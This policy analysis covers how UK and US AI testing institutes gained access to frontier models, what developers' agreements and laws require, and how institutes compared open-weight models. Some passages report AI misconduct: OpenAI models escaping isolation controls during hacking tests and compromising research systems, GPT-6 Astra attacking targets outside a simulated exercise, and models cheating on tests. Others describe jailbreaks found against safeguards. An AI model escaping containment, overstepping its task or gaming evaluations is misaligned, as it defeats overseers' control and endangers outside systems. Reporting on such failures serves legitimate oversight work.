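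- May 2025: it published an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse.

This makes it plausible that AISI influenced OpenAI, but the dates alone don't prove it. OpenAI presents safety cases as a practice from other industries, and Joshua Clymer and three other researchers had proposed them for advanced AI systems in March 2024, five months before AISI's announcement. AISI's contribution was to work out what some parts of a safety case would contain. Some of that work is now out of date, such as a template for arguing that a model lacks hacking ability. It is of little use for GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every run. A developer with such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards and monitoring will prevent harm.

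Developers were probably ahead on the practices needed for training itself, because they run the training and see its failures first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, during internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them and then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An institute that receives a model shortly before release would have little chance to observe such a failure as it happened. AISI had its own incident that summer, so both organisations had recent reasons to write about controls, and OpenAI's two-week lead does not mean that AISI was following it.

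AISI and OpenAI differ in tone because AISI needs developers to give it models and cannot require anything, so a demand would risk its access for no gain. OpenAI can call for requirements with little risk to itself, especially if it already meets them and some competitors do not. The same policy paper supports stronger public institutions that would test models before release. This is useful evidence that OpenAI accepts government testing in principle, but its behaviour when a test delays a launch would be better evidence.

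### From Seoul to the US pact

Four texts between 2024 and 2026 dealt with outside testing in increasingly different ways:

| Text | Legal force | Outside testing | Role of government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Voluntary | Companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Includes tests by home governments |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Voluntary, but a way to meet duties under the AI Act | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | None required; any qualified independent evaluator will do |
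| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Law | Large developers disclose how they use third parties | None specified; developers explain how they use national standards |
| US pact, September 2026 | Voluntary, with no stated penalty | External auditors check companies' controls | None reported |

The Seoul commitments grew out of a document the UK government released before the Bletchley summit, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which encouraged developers to publish their safety policies. In Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to do so, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All the policies METR studied for the report's first version, in August 2024, used capability thresholds.

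Companies had started writing safety policies before the institutes could have influenced them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, two months before AISI's launch. The British government pressed other companies to follow at a summit where a refusal would have been noticeable. AISI held an invitation-only conference in the autumn of 2024 to help companies and researchers design the policies. Without the summits, the leading developers would probably still have had safety policies, but companies such as Naver and G42 would have had less reason to write them.

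The Seoul commitments' wording on testing also favours some governments over others. Under the commitments, companies should consider evaluations by independent testers, their home governments, and other bodies those governments consider appropriate. The home government of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is the United States, so the wording gave AISI no claim of its own to test their models. This mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

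The European Union went further. Its AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how a developer can meet that duty. Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The second exception makes the supply of competent testers legally important, because if few outsiders can test a model well, more developers can fairly argue that they couldn't find a suitable one.

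The code also requires evaluations to meet three scientific standards, which the Network's guidance repeats. Internal validity means a score reflects the ability the tester meant to measure and not, for instance, the model's access to an answer left in a file. External validity means the result would hold in real use. Reproducibility means somebody else could run the test and get a similar result. All three terms are common in science, so their use in the code is not evidence that its drafters took them from an institute.

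The evidence of influence through people is better. Yoshua Bengio, who led one of the code's working groups, had earlier chaired an international scientific report on AI safety that AISI coordinated. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair, had helped set up AISI while working as a government adviser. Both would have known its methods well, and the code lists question sets, task-based tests, red teaming and uplift studies among its examples of evaluation methods. But others used these methods too. OpenAI, for example, had published an uplift study on biological threats with 100 participants in January 2024.

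The legal duty to evaluate is even harder to credit to the institutes. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, about five weeks after the Bletchley summit, when AISI had published almost nothing about how to test. The institutes could have influenced how the code describes a good evaluation, but the duty would have existed without them. The EU's AI Office, which belongs to the Network, enforces that duty.

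California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes its logic as letting companies design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, while giving government bodies ways to verify their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much third-party evaluators were involved, though a developer could meet this requirement by reporting that none were.

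Institutes can influence developers indirectly through SB 53, because a large developer's framework must also explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. A developer could cite NIST's benchmark guidance or explain why it uses something else. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have explicitly required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The institute has since changed its name twice, so SB 53's reference to general standards has proved more durable.

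Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and they advise California to strengthen its supply of evaluators. The institutes' guidance could help meet that need even if no state law mentions it. California would still have had plenty to draw on without the institutes, because METR and other nonprofits were already testing models and developers were publishing safety policies.

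The newer laws also cover a period that pre-release testing can miss, when a developer is already using a model internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, explains that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code all require developers to plan for risks from this use. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If an institute tests a model only shortly before release, the developer's staff may already have relied on it for weeks. Legislators acted on this before AISI, which responded to much the same problem in its October 2026 proposals.

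At the end of September 2026, the heads of the largest technology companies signed the US pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding". According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the companies agreed to maintain internal controls and work with external auditors, who are to check that the controls work and that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

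An audit of a company's controls differs from a test of what its model can do, and is closer to AISI's recent work on developers' internal monitoring. But TechSpot reports no role for CAISI in the pact, even though the centre already had voluntary testing agreements with several of the companies. Trump also promised a board to oversee safety, but did not name its members. If the administration had regarded its own testing centre as the natural authority, this would have been an obvious place to mention it. The pact therefore suggests that outside checks had become normal enough for every large developer to accept, but it gives little support to the idea that a government institute should carry them out.

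Britain is the clearest case of a country with testing expertise but no legislation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's work but says the UK has no legal framework for frontier AI. It identifies ten gaps, including that no one independently verifies companies' safety claims and that companies have no duty to produce safety evidence before release. The committee wants the government, informed by research and accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. Europe and California legislated without an institute of AISI's size, so a strong institute seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a law on testing.

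Governments can also give guidance force through purchasing, without passing a new law. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies may buy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a British equivalent, in which AISI would help define the testing that critical infrastructure needs, and the national accreditation body would certify firms able to do it. A supplier that wants the contract would then have to meet the standard.

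### What developers and institutes disclose

A developer usually reports its safety tests in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model. System cards began as a voluntary practice, but SB 53 allows companies to use them for the required information about third-party evaluators, so they have become partly legal documents. The practice of letting outsiders test an unreleased model and naming them is older than the institutes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, released in March 2023, described tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR.

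The institutes made governments part of this practice, and they have published some results themselves. These are the main cases in which AISI has named an unreleased model that it tested:

| Model | Date published | Testers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | November 2024 | AISI and the US institute | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards |
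| OpenAI's o1 | December 2024 | AISI and the US institute | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | Whether the model acts against its users' intentions |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | AISI | Attacks on targets outside a simulated exercise |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | AISI | Attacks on a hardened network |

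The two joint reports of 2024 covered several kinds of risk. The later publications go into more detail on a single subject, which makes them more useful to researchers but gives the public a narrower view of each model. All five models come from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's list of publications includes no tests of unreleased models from Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. AISI may still have tested some, because an institute can report privately to a developer.

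The United States now publishes less about its model testing than it once did. OECD.AI's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that CAISI has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Of the six large American developers, only Meta is not on that list. Yet the recent model evaluations on NIST's website are of Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, which CAISI can test without anyone's permission. The British institute publishes more findings about American models than CAISI does.

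Knowing that a government tested a model is of limited value without details of the test. A statement such as "AISI tested this version for four days with its hacking safeguards off" helps a reader judge what the test could have missed, while "government experts tested this model before release" does not. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's contribution to the Network's series, argues that a report should give people enough information to understand the results and use them responsibly. SB 53 requires less, since a developer can describe how far outsiders were involved without giving their findings.

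If the institutes had never existed, system cards would probably still name METR, Apollo Research and other private testers, and California could have written the same disclosure rule. But readers would not have the government's findings on some of the most capable models, including unwelcome findings such as GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside its simulated exercise.

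## What developers give the institutes and what they get back

AISI could test GPT-6 Astra before its release only because OpenAI chose to share it. Neither Britain nor the United States requires developers by law to hand over unreleased models. A developer that shares one gives up some secrecy and some of its engineers' time. In return, skilled outsiders look for flaws in the model, and some of them know things about weapons and hostile states that the company doesn't. The developer can also tell customers and politicians that a government has tested the model.

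An institute and a developer have to agree on the terms of access. The institute may receive the final model or an earlier version, with safeguards on, off or adjustable. It may have months to test the model before release, or only days. The tests may run on the developer's computers or on government machines cleared for secret material. The two sides also have to agree on who may publish the results. No published agreement lets an institute stop a release, so the developer still decides whether to release a model.

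### The pledges of 2023 and the agreements of 2024

At the Downing Street meeting in 2023, Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to promise his government access to their latest models before release, according to TIME. More companies joined at the Bletchley summit that November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

The Bletchley wording was looser than Sunak's promise. According to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), governments and companies "recognised" that both had a role in testing models before and after release. No company committed to providing a particular model by a particular date. UKTN's *Rishi Sunak announces AI model test plan* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the plan was voluntary or binding.

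In early 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressed AISI to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. AISI already had access to Google's unreleased Gemini Ultra. Later that year, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI a model before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. Politico's list may have been incomplete, because a developer can share a model without either side announcing it.

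On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), and NIST published the announcement but not the memoranda themselves.

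Within four months, the two institutes published joint tests of a model from each company. A specific agreement with a named institute seems to have worked better than a summit statement, although AISI also had another year to show the companies it could do the work.

### The British memoranda

Britain publishes its memoranda in full, but they contain little about testing. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, has one sentence on AISI, which commits the two sides to continue researching the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, the partnership "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

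The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) has the strongest wording. In it, Google DeepMind agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum runs for 36 months but does not define "priority", so Google DeepMind could share a model a month before release or a day after it and claim to have complied either way.

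All three memoranda are, by their own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. They do not affect any binding agreements, so separate contracts may exist, for example on confidentiality, with terms the public cannot see.

Most of each document covers other business, such as AI tools for public services, data centres and scientific research. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, for instance, will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer. The memorandum rules out any advantage for Google when the government buys services, but a company hoping to sell to the British state still has a reason to stay on good terms with the department that runs AISI.

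Google DeepMind and AISI signed a second memorandum, on research, the same day. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes shared access to the company's models, data and ideas, along with joint publications. The arrangement gives AISI's researchers material they could not get elsewhere, but it also makes AISI a collaborator of a company whose products it is supposed to test critically.

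### The agreements of May 2026 and the deleted announcement

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on 5 May 2026, is the most detailed public account of the American terms. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Testing can take place in classified environments and involve experts from other agencies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models, but it has published very few of them.

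NIST added that it had renegotiated "previously announced partnerships" to match the Trump administration's priorities, but it did not explain what had changed. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes these as earlier deals with the same three companies. NIST may instead have meant its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers named in the 2024 announcement.

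Six days later, the Commerce Department's page about the agreements had disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first produced an error message and then led to CAISI's website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the disappearance.

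NIST's list of news about the centre supports the reports of a removal. In early December, it had no entry for the agreements, although it included announcements from before and after them. The announcement's text was never secret, because NIST had also emailed the opening paragraphs to subscribers.

The removal does not show that the government cancelled the agreements. In July, CAISI and AISI compared a Chinese model with closed American models whose safeguards were disabled, which the public cannot access. At least some developers were therefore still giving one or both institutes special access two months after the removal. The removal did make the agreements harder to check, since the government had published only a summary of them.

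The public texts leave most of the practical terms open:

| Agreement | Access described | When | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Joint work on testing the next generation of models | Before and after release | The statement |
| US with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Major new models | Before and after release | An announcement |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with AISI | Not stated | Full text |
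| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible sharing of technical information | Not stated | Full text |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | Not stated | Full text |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Evaluations, often with reduced safeguards | Before and after release | An announcement, later removed |

None of these texts sets a minimum number of days for testing or specifies whether a developer can block publication. The New York Times reported that AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, and that security experts widely cited the findings.

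### Flaws found and fixed

Developers benefit most clearly when the institutes find weaknesses in their products. OpenAI and Anthropic both described such cases on 12 September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects. In one, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user, in July 2025 and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

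Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand the system and prepare for security testing. But CAISI did the later testing on the released product, so the public version contained the flaws until OpenAI fixed them.

In the second project, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models for biological weapons. The testing began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models without the usual refusals, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that AISI could test the others separately. The two teams met about once a week.

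AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI made engineering changes, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers, which detect harmful content. By the end, AISI considered the system substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat the safeguards across many different requests, but developing one now set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

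Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives fewer numbers but describes a larger change. Both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects attempts to get around a model's safeguards, including before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the institutes models with every level of protection from none to full, and showed them the classifiers' scores for each message. It patched some of the weaknesses they found. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure the whole safeguard system, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others of the same kind.

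Both accounts come from the companies, which had good reason to choose cases that ended well. CAISI pointed readers to the two posts as descriptions of "concrete security improvements" that resulted from its work, and UK AISI also welcomed them. None of the four organisations has published a list of the flaws that developers left unfixed, so outsiders cannot calculate what share they fixed.

It is also hard to know how much safer the public became. OpenAI acknowledged that some of AISI's findings depended on tools and information that a real attacker would not have. Such flaws may be worth fixing before someone finds them another way, but they are weaker evidence of immediate danger. AISI was also one of several testers, and OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards. Still, a redesign and more than a dozen vulnerability reports are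 good evidence that the institutes found problems the companies' own staff had missed.

### Other reasons to cooperate

Developers also want knowledge that only governments have. Anthropic mentions their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). Microsoft argues in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments". It announced agreements with the US and UK institutes in May 2026. The UK agreement also covers how chatbots affect users in sensitive situations, according to UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*.

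Developers also benefit commercially if testing makes people trust their models. OpenAI listed "increasing adoption of AI" among the results of its work with the institutes, and Microsoft linked testing to public confidence. A bank or hospital deciding whether to use a model may find a government test more reassuring than the developer's own.

Regulation may be another reason developers cooperate. When OpenAI signed its US agreement in August 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", according to SC Media. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came amid a growing push for AI regulation, including a controversial California bill. A year later, Hersey's *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (2025) described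 the companies' enthusiasm for voluntary testing as part of an effort to prevent strict British and American rules.

The evidence for this motive is mostly timing. The motive is compatible with the others, since a company can want both better security and fewer laws. But if Hersey is right, the institutes' access depends partly on the possibility of legislation, which they have no power to pass. A government that rules out legislation would then make its testers less useful to the companies.

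Access also has drawbacks for developers. Tests can delay a launch, and an institute may publish something embarrassing. An unreleased model is a valuable secret, and The Next Web reported that several US officials had publicly questioned whether the government should have such models, because foreign spies might try to steal them.

### Late and partial access

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case of late access before September 2026. It took five months for the public to learn when AISI had received the model:

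- **25 March 2025:** Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its name for a system card.
- **Early April:** Google did not answer Fortune (2025) when it asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model. Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini.
- **16 April:** Google published a short model card, 22 days after the release.
- **28 April:** a longer version mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.
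- **29 August:** 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI, but only after the release.

In April, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, defended the release as "experimental" and said the company had already run safety tests. By then Google had made the model available to all its free users. In August, a spokesperson said that Google was meeting its public commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). That was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that AISI had tested the model before anyone could use it.

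The Seoul commitments on outside evaluations were worded loosely enough that Google could give AISI a model late without breaking them. Google's secrecy about who tested its model is harder to defend. The companies had also promised to disclose how outsiders, including governments, took part in their tests, and PauseAI UK (2025) based its complaint partly on that promise. The commitments allowed exceptions for sensitive commercial information, but Google later named AISI and three private testers without apparent harm, so it is hard to see why it could not have done so in April.

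The British government did not publicly press Google on this. Asked in July whether the company had complied, the minister Feryal Clark said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI was in continuing discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)). Her department needs Google's cooperation and wants its investment, so it may have preferred to raise any complaint privately.

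Other developers drew less attention. xAI took part in the Bletchley session on testing, but by late August 2025 it had not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. It is unclear whether AISI received an advance copy. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because DeepMind's London headquarters was close by.

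Access can also be partial. AISI lacked full access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models in its study of cheating, so it could say less about why those models cheated. OpenAI had shared its monitoring models' reasoning with AISI in 2025. Access therefore varies between projects as well as between companies.

### Testing without permission

CAISI can test open-weight models without anyone's consent. Its first published tests of such models, in 2025, covered several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, was only a modest improvement on one of those DeepSeek models.

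In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It ran the model on rented cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check its set-up for mistakes, it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. It had also fixed its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which the Chinese model did well.

CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine the scores. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises with ability. CAISI converts abilities into points, and each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so DeepSeek's odds on any task should be about a third of Opus's.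 If Opus solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so DeepSeek's should be about 3 to 1, or a 75% success rate.

By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models that were only two months old. Some of CAISI's scores help explain the disagreement:

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
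|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all in science or mathematics, and trailed it badly on hacking, software translation and abstract reasoning. Using a single ability score means assuming that one model has the same advantage over another on every task, which is untrue here. The "eight months" gap is therefore an average that depends on which fields CAISI included and its decision to weight them equally, and DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks produced a smaller gap.

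CAISI answers that criticism by saying its selection was better, because it chose its benchmarks in advance and included non-public tasks, which are less likely to have appeared in training data. This is a good argument, although outsiders cannot inspect the private tasks to see whether they are fair. CAISI also limited agents to between 500,000 and 1 million tokens per task, counting some tokens more heavily than others. AISI's research suggests that such low limits can hide much of what recent models can do, and they may affect some of the compared models more than others. The hacking score is less certain than the other scores because CAISI estimated it from only some of the tasks.

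Politics is another reason for caution. NIST has assigned the centre to assess "the state of international SI competition" (SI is the administration's term for superintelligence), and an American agency might like to find that American models are ahead. But CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, its closest American competitor on price and ability.

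AISI's separate tests are a better check. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. Each model had five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, set at levels from technically minded beginner to expert with ten years' experience. The models also attempted The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

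On the short tasks, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. It was just under seven months behind on the network attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network attack. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

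CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found, as AISI did, that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's. The two institutes work closely together, so their findings are not fully independent, but their agreement makes national bias a less likely explanation.

AISI reported several weaknesses in its study. It did not tune its methods to the open-weight models, which probably made those models look slightly weaker than they are. It used only a few network simulations and tested only hacking. The short tasks had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI had already found too low for recent models. AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and more tasks, and the Chinese models still matched the same closed models.

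Cost may matter as much to an attacker as the gap in ability between models. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus. The models' safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests.

### What is lost without consent

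In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI together tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the eleven days between its launch and the planned release of its weights. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the launch. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a small selection of tests. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a 32-step test, in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It could also write partial attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, but it never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about half.

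That comparison still depended on American developers agreeing to let their models be tested without the normal safeguards. With the safeguards on, the models might have refused many of the tasks, and Kimi K3 would have looked closer to the frontier than it was. Institutes without special access could measure a new open-weight model well but would struggle to determine how far it was behind the frontier.

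Outsiders can do only limited testing of a publicly sold closed model without the developer's permission. They can buy access, but the developer may ban anyone who keeps trying to defeat the model's safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI turned off its banning system for AISI, which could otherwise have lost its accounts for this kind of testing.

The biggest loss with open-weight models is the chance to fix what the tests find. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI says its estimate of the gap is useful to defenders, who can use it to judge roughly how long they have before today's best hacking abilities become available without restrictions. Tests of open-weight models can therefore influence security teams and governments, but give an institute much less influence over how a developer prepares its next release.

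### Can a dependent tester set its own terms?

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quoted him in September 2026, after Anthropic had withheld the model from AISI. If a developer can end the arrangement whenever it likes, an institute may also hesitate to ask for more time, publish bad results or criticise the developer.

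A developer that refuses a test loses free expert testing and may have to explain to customers, journalists and legislators why it turned the testers away. It should agree when the benefits of testing plus the drawbacks of refusing outweigh the drawbacks of giving access. An institute can therefore keep asking for better terms until agreeing is no better for the developer than refusing, and it is most likely to succeed with requests that also help the developer.

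Up to August 2026, developers seem to have given the institutes mostly what served their own interests. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them generous access to prototypes and internal documents for work on safeguards that the companies already wanted to strengthen. No public agreement gives an institute a minimum testing period, a guaranteed right to publish or the power to delay a launch, all of which would mainly burden the developer. The institutes may have won such terms privately, but Google's late delivery of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that AISI could not rely on getting models before release.

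The same case is the main evidence that refusal damages a company's reputation. Google would not discuss AISI's involvement in April 2025, admitted the late delivery in August under pressure from parliamentarians, and promised "priority technical access" in December. The sequence suggests that criticism helped, but the promise was part of a much wider deal with the British government, and Google had been working with AISI since 2023. The criticism also came too late to affect the launch, and hundreds of millions of people could use the model in the meantime.

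Reputational pressure works best on a company that cares about its standing in Britain. Google had reason to care, with an office full of researchers in London and a memorandum to negotiate. But the pressure works only if people find out about a refusal. For five months, nobody outside Google and AISI could tell from public sources whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which limited the damage to Google's reputation.

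There is better evidence against the fear that an institute will hide bad news to keep its access. AISI published unflattering findings about OpenAI's models in July and September 2026, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release in November. However, outsiders cannot see what AISI chose not to publish, and a developer under less scrutiny might have reacted differently.

AISI could make it harder for developers to refuse access by publishing a list of when it received each major model, in what form and for how long. The parliamentarians asked Google for much the same information in 2025. Developers that share models early would have little to fear, while the others would have to explain themselves at launch. But a developer that disliked the list could stop sharing anything, and AISI would then need its government to defend it.

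## What state backing adds and what it takes away

The main ways a government can support its institute are to pay for staff and computers, share classified knowledge of threats, give testers legal power over developers, and use its diplomatic influence with other countries. AISI and CAISI have had very different amounts of each kind of support. In 2026 the US government used its power over developers with little reference to CAISI, and for about a month it discouraged them from giving new models to AISI.

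### Money, secrets, law and diplomacy

| Kind of support | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities | About $15 million in 2026 |
| Classified knowledge | Close ties to British intelligence | Some classified testing, but another agency now leads on cyber |
| Legal power over developers | None | None |
| Diplomatic weight | Promises of access made at meetings and summits that Britain hosted | Little needed, since most leading developers are American |

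CAISI's $15 million includes both its yearly allocation from Congress and money from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI has almost six times that much money and more than three times CAISI's staff. Money is probably the easiest kind of support to get from outside government. Private donors, for example, helped Arcadia pay for Inspect Evals.

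Classified knowledge is harder to replace. A model may know a lot of textbook science but be no help with the few steps at which most attempts to build a weapon fail, and many of the people who can tell testers which steps those are work for governments. AISI has access to such people through the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025. CAISI can test models in classified settings with experts from other agencies, but since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US counterpart of GCHQ, has led classified tests of hacking ability.

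Neither institute can force a developer to do anything. Diplomacy has partly made up for this in AISI's case, because a prime minister could ask company heads for access in person and a summit made any refusal easy to notice. But this pressure works only while the developers' own government tolerates it.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

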